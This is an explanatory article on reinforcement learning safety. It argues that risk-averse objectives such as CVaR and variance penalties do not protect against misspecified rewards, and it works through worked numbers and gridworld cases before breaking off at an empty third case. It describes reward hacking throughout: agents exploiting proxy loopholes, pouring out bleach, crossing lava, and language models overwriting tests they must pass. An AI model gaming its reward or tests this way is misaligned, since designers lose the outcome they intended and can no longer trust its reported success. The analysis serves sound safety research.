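# Why risk aversion over outcomes does not protect against a misspecified reward

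## Rewards, returns and two kinds of uncertainty

If an agent's reward function is wrong, disliking chance variation in its rewards does not protect against the error. Uncertainty about which reward function is right can sometimes help, if the agent is also reluctant to take actions that score badly under even one plausible candidate.

A careful driver is using an old map. She prefers roads where the traffic hardly varies, and would rather arrive reliably at 9:50 than gamble on 9:30. The map shows a quiet lane over a bridge that the council demolished last year. Her caution about traffic gives her no reason to avoid the lane, which looks like the most dependable route on the map. A driver who suspected that the map was out of date, and kept to roads that any edition would show, would avoid the lane.

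Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the reward function or trains a model to compute it, and can make mistakes in doing so. Engineers have several established ways to make an agent cautious, but whether that caution protects against mistakes in the reward depends on what the agent is cautious about.

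Researchers usually state the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action (the transition probabilities), a distribution over starting states, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, and the usual objective is to find the policy with the highest mean return. Many papers also discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

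*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small grid MDPs in which the agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 at every step, and earns 50 for entering the goal cell, which ends the episode. An agent that reaches the goal in eight steps has a return of 42. In one of these gridworlds, the way to the goal runs through a cell that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A policy that goes through this cell has a return of 50 minus the number of steps in half of its episodes and −100 in the other half. Risk aversion, in the usual sense, is a preference about this kind of spread in returns.

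### The proxy reward and the true reward

The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the function the agent is given. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the standard reason for the gap between them, which is that the designer's preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes an approximation. Leike and colleagues built this gap into a set of test gridworlds, each with a visible reward function and a hidden performance function that measures how well the agent did what the designer wanted. They call a problem a robustness problem if the two functions agree and a specification problem if they differ. They trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. After some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden function in the specification problems. Leike and colleagues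 expected this, since neither algorithm has any way to deal with a function it never observes.

A proxy reward is misspecified, in the sense that matters here, when it ranks some pair of behaviors in the opposite order from the true reward. Other differences from the true reward can be harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, by 1 to 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it is still incomplete, but it does not reverse the order of any two cleaning plans.

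That second proxy avoids such reversals because the robot can choose among only eight fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that randomize their actions, two reward functions can avoid every reversal only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. So nearly every proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order, and how much this matters depends on whether the agent finds those policies.

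*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave two common ways of ending up with a bad proxy the names still in use. One is the negative side effect, which arises when the designer leaves a harm out of the reward. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone.

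Reward hacking arises when the designer rewards a signal that normally accompanies the goal, and the agent finds a way to produce the signal without achieving the goal. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can shut its eyes. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach because cleaning offices takes a lot of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

With the vase, the agent is indifferent to the harm and causes it for some small advantage elsewhere. With the bleach, the agent has a positive incentive to do the wrong thing and to do more of it. Both cases involve a loophole, meaning behavior that scores well under the proxy and badly under the true reward.

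People also use "reward hacking" more loosely than this. Skalse and colleagues apply the term whenever optimizing a proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, which includes side effects. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies it to a single policy change that raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected return under the reward the designer intended. A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, points out that people now also use the term for language models that cheat on a task in the prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests their code has to pass. Such cheating can appear even if no training reward encouraged it. The claim about risk aversion is about errors in a reward function that an agent optimizes, so it does not cover cheating that arises in some other way.

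### Two ways to measure outcome risk

Outcome risk aversion is a dislike of chance variation in the return, where the return is measured by one fixed reward function. Two precise definitions of it are in wide use.

Conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share α of returns. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return, as Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, explain. Some authors work with costs instead of rewards, so that the bad outcomes lie in the upper tail. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, do so, and also prove that CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst changes to the transition probabilities that a fixed budget allows. For a return G, *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) gives the general formula

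$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F_G^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_G^{-1}(u)$ is the return at the u-th quantile. In practice one lines up the possible returns from worst to best, gives each a width equal to its probability, cuts off the line at α, and averages what lies to the left of the cut.

Suppose a policy has a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. The worst tenth of the returns is all −10s, so CVaR at 0.1 is −10. The worst fifth is half −10s and half 10s, so CVaR at 0.2 is (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 0. For any α of at least 0.1, CVaR is 10 − 2/α, which rises to the mean of 8 at α = 1.

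A popular shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile. This works for smooth distributions and fails here. The 0.2-quantile is already 10, so "at or below" takes in everything and yields 8. *Beyond Expected Values* gives an equivalent formula that copes with lumps of probability:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - G)_+\big]\right\},$$

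where $(\cdot)_+$ keeps positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. At α = 0.2 the best choice of η is 10. The expected shortfall below 10 is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and 10 − 2/0.2 = 0, as before.

The other measure is the variance penalty. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - k\,\mathrm{Var}(G),$$

where a larger weight k means more aversion and k = 0 restores the ordinary mean. In the example every return has a square of 100, so the variance is 100 − 8² = 36. The objective is easy to state and hard to optimize: *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large instance efficiently.

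The table sets the example beside a policy with a lucky tail and a policy with no chance in it at all.

| Return | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.9, −10 with probability 0.1 | 8 | −10 | 0 | 36 |
| 6 with probability 0.9, 26 with probability 0.1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the mean prefers the policy that risks −10 to the certain 5. A CVaR agent switches to the certain 5 once α drops below 0.4, and an agent with a variance penalty switches once k exceeds 1/12. Both measures work as intended here, but they treat a lucky tail differently. A variance penalty treats the policy with a chance of 26 exactly like the one that risks −10, because the two have the same mean and variance, while CVaR counts only the worst outcomes.

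Variance also does not scale in proportion to the units of reward, as Gagne and Dayan mention. At k = 0.05, the risky policy scores 6.2 and beats the certain 5. Doubling all the rewards changes nothing about the task, but the risky policy then scores 16 − 7.2 = 8.8 and loses to the certain 10. CVaR doubles with the rewards, so the choice stays the same. This makes CVaR the fairer test of the claim, although the claim is meant to hold for both measures.

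### Chance and ignorance

Both measures summarize a probability distribution, and probabilities can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains even when the agent knows perfectly how the world works. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of data supports a better prediction of heads than 50%. The cell that stops the agent half the time is another example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. Whether the bridge on the old map still stands is an epistemic question, because the answer is already fixed and a phone call would reveal it.

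Uncertainty about which reward function is the true one is also epistemic. The designer either cares about the vase or she doesn't, and this does not vary at random between episodes. *EUBRL* (2025), a method for exploration, already treats rewards this way. It represents an agent's epistemic uncertainty as a belief over the parameters of its world model, which can include where the rewards are and how large they are.

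Evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it bears on what is unknown. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case where all the training data come from one region, in which the labels are fair coin flips, while in a second region the label equals a hidden bit. More data from the first region would not help identify the bit, but one observation from the second would reveal it. A designer who tests her robot only on grass and dirt is in much the same position. More runs on those terrains would not show how she feels about one that never came up, but asking her might.

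A risk measure can leave out epistemic uncertainty entirely, even when the reward is correct. In an experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), an agent drives a car across a grid to a target, with plenty of data about the safe cells and very little about a hazard on the short route. One agent estimates the crash probability from the data and then optimizes CVaR as if the estimate were exact. It is unsafe as long as it has little data on the hazard. Another agent applies CVaR to the whole set of probabilities consistent with the data, and it avoids the short route from the start. Once the crash probability is known, CVaR alone is enough to rule out that route. The overconfident agent lacked information about the world, which it would eventually get by driving. It is much less clear that driving would ever correct a reward function that gave crashes the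 wrong value.

The term "risk" can refer to either kind of uncertainty. *R2L* (2025) uses it for variability from either source. Gagne and Dayan say that CVaR in their model of human choice mixes aversion to chance with aversion to not knowing the probabilities, and they call the mixture risk sensitivity. So "a risk-averse agent" may have one reward function and dislike bad luck, or have many candidate reward functions and dislike being wrong about which one is true. The claim that risk aversion over outcomes does not protect against a misspecified reward depends on this distinction.

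### The two halves of the claim

Suppose, using the numbers from the table, that a shortcut always has a return of 10 under the proxy and a longer road always has a return of 5. Suppose also that the proxy has a one in ten chance of being wrong, in which case the shortcut's true return is always −10 and the road's is still 5. An agent that uses only the proxy calculates a variance of 0 for the shortcut and a CVaR of 10 at every α, so it takes the shortcut however risk-averse it is.

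The agent now has a posterior (a probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence) that assigns 0.9 to the proxy and 0.1 to the alternative. The shortcut is therefore worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. These are the same figures as in the table's top row, but they no longer average out over repeated trips, because a thousand trips by the shortcut are either all good or all bad.

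Even so, the posterior alone does not change the agent's choice. The shortcut still averages 8 and the road 5, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that an agent that maximizes this average behaves as if it had a single reward function, the mean of the candidates. To choose the road, the agent must also be averse to reward uncertainty, meaning it prefers policies that do acceptably under the less favorable rewards it thinks possible.

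The claim has two halves, and one could be true without the other. The first is that risk aversion over outcomes does not protect against a misspecified reward. Amodei and colleagues seem to assume something like this. They discuss risk-sensitive criteria under safe exploration, where the designer has the right objective and the danger comes from the learning, and they discuss reward uncertainty under side effects, where the objective is wrong. But this is a way of classifying research problems, and it doesn't show what a risk-averse agent would do with a bad proxy. If exploiting a loophole in the proxy were also risky, risk aversion might well keep the agent from doing it.

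Uncertainty about the reward can protect against misspecification if the agent is averse to that uncertainty, but this depends on which reward functions the agent considers possible. Amodei and colleagues warn that when several reward functions are combined, some bad behaviors may affect all of them in a correlated way. If every candidate in the posterior values the shortcut at 10, the agent will take it however averse it is to uncertainty about the reward.

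## Why a risk measure inherits the errors of its reward function

To calculate CVaR or the variance penalty for a policy, an agent needs only the possible proxy returns and their probabilities. Suppose the box-moving robot has a proxy return of 42 if it goes straight through the vase and 40 if it goes around. The designer would give up far more than 2 points to keep the vase, but the proxy leaves out her loss. The proxy return for breaking the vase is therefore 42, and it would still be 42 if the vase were worth 10,000 points to her.

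The same holds for any harm that the proxy omits. Two true reward functions can assign completely different values to the harm without changing the agent's list, its CVaR at any α, or its variance penalty at any k. A risk-averse agent might still avoid the vase for an unrelated reason, such as a slippery floor beside it that makes the proxy returns on that route vary a lot. Such luck is common enough in some settings to matter.

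### When nothing is left to chance

Many loopholes involve no chance. In a deterministic environment, each action in each state has only one possible result. If the starting state is also fixed, a policy that never randomizes has a single possible return, g. Every quantile of the return is then g, so CVaR is g at every α. The variance is zero, so the mean minus the variance penalty is also g, whatever the weight k. An agent that ranks these policies by either measure therefore ranks them as a risk-neutral agent would.

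If the agent randomized its actions, its returns would vary again, but this gives it no reason to leave the loophole. In a deterministic environment, a randomized policy's mean return is an average of returns the agent could get for certain, so it can't exceed the best of them. Neither CVaR nor the mean minus a penalty can exceed the mean, so randomizing can't raise either one above that best return.

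A similar inequality covers environments with chance in them. Let ℓ be a loophole policy whose proxy return is certain, and suppose that no other policy has a higher mean proxy return. Then for any policy π and any α,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_\pi) \le \mathbb{E}[G_\pi] \le \mathbb{E}[G_\ell] = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_\ell).$$

No choice of α makes the agent prefer π to the loophole. The same argument applies if we replace CVaR with the variance penalty, so no choice of k does either.

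Risk aversion can even make an agent exploit a loophole that it would otherwise have ignored. In the earlier table, a CVaR agent with α below 0.4 chooses a guaranteed reward of 5 over a risky policy with a mean reward of 8. If the risky policy does the intended task and the guaranteed reward comes from a loophole, the agent exploits the loophole because it is risk-averse.

### Errors of a fixed size

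Suppose now that the environment does involve chance, and that the proxy overstates every return of some policy by the same amount c. If the true return is G, the proxy return is G + c. Adding c to a random return shifts each of its quantiles by c, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G+c) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\big(F_G^{-1}(u)+c\big)\,du = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)+c.$$

With the variance penalty, the mean rises by c and the variance does not change:

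$$\mathbb{E}[G+c]-k\,\mathrm{Var}(G+c) = \mathbb{E}[G]-k\,\mathrm{Var}(G)+c.$$

Both objectives overstate the policy by exactly c, and neither α nor k has any effect on the error.

In finance, a risk measure is called cash-invariant if adding a sure amount to the return raises the measure's value by that amount. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) requires a "monetary risk measure" to be both cash-invariant and monotone, where monotone means that a return at least as high in every outcome never gets a lower value. CVaR meets both conditions. Cash invariance makes sense for portfolios, since $100 in the bank is worth $100 whatever the rest of the portfolio does. But a cash-invariant measure also counts a sure amount in full when that amount exists only in a faulty reward function.

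If the proxy overstates all policies by the same c, the ranking survives and no harm follows. The trouble comes when it overstates some policies more than others. Suppose it overstates a shortcut by c and is right about a road. The CVaR agent takes the shortcut whenever

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\text{shortcut}})+c > \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\text{road}}).$$

Changing α can affect this comparison only through the spread of the true returns. In the earlier example, the shortcut's true return is −10, c is 20, and there is no spread, so the comparison stays at 10 against 5 for every α.

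### Errors that vary

Errors usually differ from one episode to the next. Let ε be the size of the largest, so that the proxy return $\tilde G$ always lies between G − ε and G + ε. Because CVaR is monotone, the CVaR of $\tilde G$ lies between the CVaRs of these two limits. Because it is cash-invariant, those are $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)-\varepsilon$ and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)+\varepsilon$. Therefore

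$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\tilde G)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The bound does not depend on α. No choice of α could tighten it in the worst case, because a proxy that overstates every return by ε produces an error of exactly ε at every α.

This guarantee is useful when ε is small for every policy. An agent that maximizes the proxy CVaR may overrate the policy it picks by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so the true CVaR of its choice is at most 2ε below the best. But an agent that maximizes the plain mean has the same guarantee for the true mean, so risk aversion adds no protection against errors in the reward. And the error is large for a policy that exploits a loophole. With the shortcut, ε is 20, so the guarantee allows a loss of 40 in a choice between two routes whose true returns differ by only 15.

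A designer may know the average error in the proxy return better than the largest error, and in that case risk aversion makes the guarantee worse. The error in the mean is at most the average absolute error, while the error in CVaR can be 1/α times as large. This is because, in the formula for CVaR that maximizes over η, the shortfall $(\eta-G)_+$ changes by no more than G does, and the formula divides the average shortfall by α. Suppose the true return is 10 in 90% of episodes and −10 in the rest, but the proxy records 10 in every episode. The average error is 2, and the proxy mean is 10 instead of 8. CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 instead of −10, an error of 20.

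CVaR at 0.1 depends only on the worst tenth of the returns, and this proxy is wrong about that tenth. If a proxy were wrong only about the best returns, CVaR would help the agent by leaving those errors out.

The variance penalty is not monotone, so it does not satisfy even the bound of ε. At k = 0.1, a policy that returns 6 with probability 0.9 and 26 with probability 0.1 scores 4.4. A policy that always returns 6 scores 6, although the first policy never returns less. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) counts mean-variance criteria among the measures that are not "coherent", meaning that they violate conditions one would expect of rational choice.

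A risk measure can greatly magnify reward errors. Suppose a policy's true return is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the proxy records 0 in both cases. The proxy is off by 1 each time, but the true objective is −k and the proxy objective is 0, so at k = 5 the agent overrates the policy by five times that error.

### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

Minimizing CVaR can protect a policy against some modeling errors, but not against errors in the reward function, even though the reward is part of the agent's model of its task. Chow and colleagues proved that CVaR is equivalent to the expected cost under worst-case transition probabilities, and they concluded that minimizing it also makes the policy robust to modeling errors. That worst case covers errors in the transition probabilities but leaves the reward function unchanged.

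The result rests on a second way of writing CVaR, its dual form. Let h be a history, meaning all the states and actions of one episode. Let P(h) be its probability under the policy and G(h) its return. For a finite number of histories, Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\min_{\xi}\sum_h P(h)\,\xi(h)\,G(h),$$

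$$\text{where } 0\le\xi(h)\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha} \ \text{ and } \ \sum_h P(h)\,\xi(h)=1.$$

Suppose an adversary can multiply the probability of each history h by a factor ξ(h) and wants to make the mean return as low as possible. No factor may exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. The adversary does best by moving as much probability as the limit allows onto the histories with the lowest returns.

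The policy that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1 has a mean return of 8. At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 5, so it can raise the probability of −10 from 0.1 to 0.5. This lowers the mean to 0, which is the CVaR at that level. At α = 0.1, the limit is 10, so the adversary can make −10 certain. At α = 1, the adversary can't raise any probability. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, it can't lower any either, and the mean stays at 8.

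CVaR gives zero weight to histories outside the worst share α, so it does not depend on how good they are. Rigter and colleagues show that several policies can therefore share the best possible CVaR, and they choose among these by expected cost. Their agent starts out cautious and becomes more aggressive once it can no longer reach an outcome bad enough to affect the CVaR. This is sensible if the cost function is correct, but with a wrong one the agent would maximize mean proxy return in the episodes that are going well and exploit any loophole it found there.

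In Chow and colleagues' formulation, the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors of its choice, but the product of these factors along any history may not exceed 1/α. If this limit is 10, the adversary could double the chance of a skid at one bend and make a skid five times as likely at the next, but it could not multiply both by ten. Many other robust methods allow the worst case at every step, which makes them much more pessimistic.

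The probability of a history is the product of its transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, it multiplies the probability of the history by the product of the factors. That product lies between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities of the histories still add up to 1. These are the conditions in the dual form of CVaR, so the worst expected cost is the CVaR.

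In the paper's notation, though, each factor depends only on the current state and the next one, and the equality then fails in some cases. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 for each tails in two fair coin flips, and its state before the second flip does not record the result of the first. The total cost is 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the mean of the worst three quarters is 4/3. An adversary with a budget of 4/3 that must treat the second flip the same way whatever the first result can raise the expected cost only to 7/6. With the same budget, an adversary that can use the whole history can raise it to 4/3. So the equivalence holds if the factors may depend on the history, and allowing this gives the adversary no new power over the costs.

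### What the adversary cannot do

The adversary can only multiply probabilities that the model already contains. Godbout and Durand point out that this affects only events with nonzero probability, so the adversary cannot create a transition that the model treats as impossible. If an agent's model gives no chance that a bridge is gone, no value of α will make the agent plan for its absence.

The adversary also cannot change the costs. Chow and colleagues take the cost to be a fixed function of the state and the action, and the same function appears on both sides of their equation. They mention that their results extend easily to random costs. An adversary could then make high-cost draws more likely, but only those the model already allows.

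The product P(h)ξ(h)G(h) in the dual form can also be read as the original probability times a changed return. On that reading, the adversary can only multiply returns by nonnegative factors, so it cannot turn a 10 into a −10. When a policy has only one possible history, the factor must be exactly 1, so the shortcut, whose proxy return is 10 with certainty, keeps that return on either reading.

An experiment by Chow and colleagues seems at first to be evidence against the claim that a risk measure inherits the errors of its reward function. An agent had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles on it. Each move carried a penalty of 1 and had a 5% chance of ending in a random neighboring cell. Hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 40 and ended the mission. The researchers computed routes on one map and tested them on 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had shifted by one cell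 with probability one half. In 400 runs, the risk-neutral agent failed more than 120 times. The risk-averse agent (α = 0.11) failed 5 times, and the total penalty on its successful routes was about 4% higher.

Shifting an obstacle changes which cell costs 40, so one could fairly call it an error in the cost function, and the risk-averse agent handled it very well. The theorem doesn't explain why, since the shifted positions had zero probability under the original map. The agent probably did well because it kept its distance from every obstacle on the map in case it slipped, and that distance was usually enough when an obstacle was off by one cell. It would have had no reason to keep its distance from an obstacle missing from the map. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that caution about chance events can help when the proxy puts a real danger in slightly the wrong place.

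In the later paper *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) say that CVaR optimization can be read as either aversion to aleatoric uncertainty or robustness to epistemic uncertainty. They study an agent with a probability distribution over transition functions. The adversary can use part of its budget to make unfavorable transition functions more probable, and the rest to make bad transitions more probable within each function. The agent is therefore averse to both kinds of uncertainty about transitions, but its reward function is the same in every candidate model.

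The mathematics does not require this. In the shortcut example, the posterior assigns probability 0.1 to the reward function under which the shortcut is worth −10, and an adversary with a budget of 10 can shift all the probability to that function. The CVaR of the shortcut at α = 0.1 therefore falls to −10, and the agent takes the road. An agent with only the proxy has in effect assigned probability zero to every other reward function, so the adversary cannot shift probability to any of them, however large its budget.

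The same limit applies to methods that don't use probabilities. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) distinguishes risk-sensitive objectives from robust ones, which optimize for the worst MDP in a set of plausible MDPs, however unlikely it is. If all the MDPs in the set share one reward function, the worst one has any errors in that function too. Some other objectives, including certain penalties for straying from a trusted policy, do correspond to an adversary who changes rewards, but CVaR and the variance penalty do not.

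### A mistake in the planning algorithm

Besides the equivalence, Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR. It works backwards through the episode and tracks how much of the adversary's budget is left. Hau and colleagues later constructed a small MDP in which this algorithm does not find the best policy, however finely it divides up the budget. In effect, the algorithm lets the agent choose its actions after the adversary has decided how to use the budget, whereas a real policy has to be in place before that decision.

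Godbout and Durand traced the failure to policies whose actions depend on the remaining budget. The adversary's most damaging plan may require a remaining budget at which such a policy would have acted differently. The algorithm then never considers that plan and reports a CVaR that is too high. They also describe an MDP in which no single policy of this kind can be the best for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because the best policies for those levels take three different actions in the same state with the same remaining budget.

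Neither finding affects the equivalence between CVaR and worst-case transitions, because the equivalence concerns the returns of a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues prove that the step-by-step calculation gives the right CVaR for such a policy. They add that another family of planning methods, which keeps track of the rewards collected so far, does not have the problem. A researcher who wants the policy with the best CVaR should use one of those methods. If the reward function is wrong, these methods will still find the policy with the best CVaR, but for returns calculated from the wrong rewards.

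### A shorter argument that proves too much

An agent that receives the same proxy and sees the same environment acts the same whether the proxy is right or wrong. This alone does not show that risk aversion over outcomes gives no protection when the proxy is wrong.

An agent that is risk-averse over outcomes acts the same whichever reward function is correct. So does an agent with a posterior over reward functions, until it gets more evidence, because its posterior is the same in both cases. If this second agent applies CVaR at 0.1 to its posterior, it takes the road and gets a true return of 5 whichever reward function is correct. Caution can therefore protect an agent when a reward function is wrong, even if the agent is just as cautious when that function is right.

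The premise does establish that an agent must give something up to protect against a wrong proxy. An agent that cannot tell whether the proxy is right cannot take the shortcut when it is right and the road when it is wrong. If the agent takes the road, it gives up 5 if the proxy is right and gains 15 if the proxy is wrong. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it loses 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3 on average.

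The agents differ in what they put into the comparison between the two routes:

| What the agent calculates | Shortcut | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only, mean | 10 | 5 | Shortcut |
| Proxy only, CVaR at 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Shortcut |
| Proxy only, variance penalty with k = 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Shortcut |
| Posterior, mean | 8 | 5 | Shortcut |
| Posterior, CVaR at 0.1 | −10 | 5 | Road |
| Posterior, variance penalty with k = 0.1 | 4.4 | 5 | Road |

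In every row, the agent makes the same choice whichever reward function is true, so the true reward function cannot explain why some agents take the road and others don't. The calculations in the first three rows leave out the possible return of −10, whatever the value of α or k. The last three include it, but only the two risk-averse agents give it enough weight to choose the road.

The premise also fails once the agent can gather evidence about the reward. If it could ask the designer, the two cases would no longer look alike. An agent with a posterior over reward functions could take the shortcut if she confirmed the proxy and the road if she didn't. An agent certain of its proxy considers no other reward function, so her answer would not change its route.

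## Three gridworld cases under one wrong reward

In a small gridworld, anyone can work out the return of every route by hand, and from that how cautious an agent must be before it changes route and how much worse off the change leaves the designer. The three cases here are invented for illustration. In each, the agent has one reward function, treats it as correct, and knows the probability of every possible outcome.

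The first two cases use this map:

```
. . . . . .
. # # # # .
. . L . . .
. # # # # .
S = = = T T
```

A robot starts at S, and the episode ends when it enters either target cell, marked T. Dots are dirt, hashes are walls, equals signs are a narrow ledge, and L is the only lava cell, which damages the robot without stopping it. The proxy reward gives −1 for each move and +20 for reaching a target. The true reward also gives −50 for entering the lava cell, but the proxy omits this penalty because the designer forgot about lava.

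### Case 1: a lava route and a dirt route

For now, a wall blocks the ledge, and every move has its intended result. The robot can go up two cells, cross through the lava corridor and come down to the target, which takes 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 moves. Or it can go up to the top row, cross there and come down, which takes 4 + 5 + 4 = 13 moves.

| Route | Proxy return | CVaR at every α | Variance | True return |
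|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 9 moves | 20 − 9 = 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 − 50 = −39 |
| Dirt, 13 moves | 20 − 13 = 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Each route has only one possible return, so the general proof applies and the agent takes the lava route at every α and every k. That route saves the agent four moves, and the designer loses 46 points.

She could have prevented this without knowing the right penalty. Any lava penalty above 4 would have made the dirt route better under the proxy, whereas no choice of α or k would have had the same effect.

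*Replay For Safety* (2021) describes a related failure in which one risk criterion cannot produce a safe policy because every move in the gridworld succeeds, so the agent never ends up in a state it didn't choose. The rewards in that gridworld were random, so a criterion that measured the spread of returns could still have helped, unlike on the lava map, where the returns have no spread.

### Case 2: caution leads the agent into the lava

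Now suppose the ledge is open. It leads to the target in four moves, for a return of 20 − 4 = 16, but the robot falls on the middle cell with probability 0.1. A fall ends the episode with a penalty of 28, so after the two moves already made, the return is −2 − 28 = −30. The proxy reward includes the correct penalty for a fall.

The mean return of the ledge is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−30) = 11.4. Its two possible returns are 46 apart, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 46² = 190.44. For α of at least 0.1, the worst share α of returns contains all the falls and some successful crossings:

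$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.1\times(-30)+(\alpha-0.1)\times 16}{\alpha} = 16-\frac{4.6}{\alpha}.$$

For smaller α it is −30.

A risk-neutral agent takes the ledge, because 11.4 is more than the 11 from going through the lava. A CVaR agent switches to the lava when 16 − 4.6/α is below 11, or when α is below 4.6/5 = 0.92. An agent with a variance penalty switches when 11.4 − 190.44k is below 11, or when k is above 0.4/190.44, about 0.0021.

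| Objective | Ledge | Lava | Dirt | Choice | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.4 | 11 | 7 | Ledge | 11.4 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 11.16 | 11 | 7 | Ledge | 11.4 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 10.89 | 11 | 7 | Lava | −39 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 6.8 | 11 | 7 | Lava | −39 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −30 | 11 | 7 | Lava | −39 |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.001 | 11.21 | 11 | 7 | Ledge | 11.4 |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.01 | 9.50 | 11 | 7 | Lava | −39 |

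The cautious agent gives up 0.4 points of mean proxy return to avoid a gamble, and the designer loses 50.4 points of mean true return. The agent does badly even judged by worst outcomes alone, because its certain −39 is lower than the −30 it was trying to avoid.

The same caution would have worked under the true reward. The lava route would have been worth −39, and the CVaR agent would have left the ledge for the dirt once 16 − 4.6/α fell below 7, at an α of about 0.51. An agent with a variance penalty would have switched at a k of about 0.023. Under either reward function, a sufficiently cautious agent leaves the ledge for whichever of the two certain routes that function ranks higher, and the proxy wrongly ranks the lava above the dirt.

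An agent on this map would drive through the lava even with an α of 0.9, which makes it barely risk-averse. Researchers usually test much smaller values. Chow and colleagues used 0.11 in their obstacle experiment, and *ACReL* (2021) uses 0.04 and 0.01 in a gridworld whose reward, unlike the one here, penalizes lava. The agent on this map would drive through the lava at those values too.

The threshold for k is less meaningful, because it would halve if the designer doubled every reward. Learning algorithms can also be sensitive to the size of rewards. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) raised the reward at the goal of a maze from 20 to 40. This reward was certain, so raising it did not affect the variance of the best risk-averse policy. Even so, three variance-based algorithms did worse, and a fourth, which had found the best risk-averse path at 20, failed to find it at 40.

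On the ledge map, a robot that falls never collects the target reward, so increasing that reward changes how the routes compare. Once the target is worth more than 24, the lava route also has the higher mean, and the risk-neutral agent takes it too.

Choosing a route at random never beats the best single route, just as in a deterministic environment. The random choice has a CVaR of at most the weighted average of the routes' CVaRs, and a variance of at least the weighted average of their variances.

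### Case 3: a steady loophole

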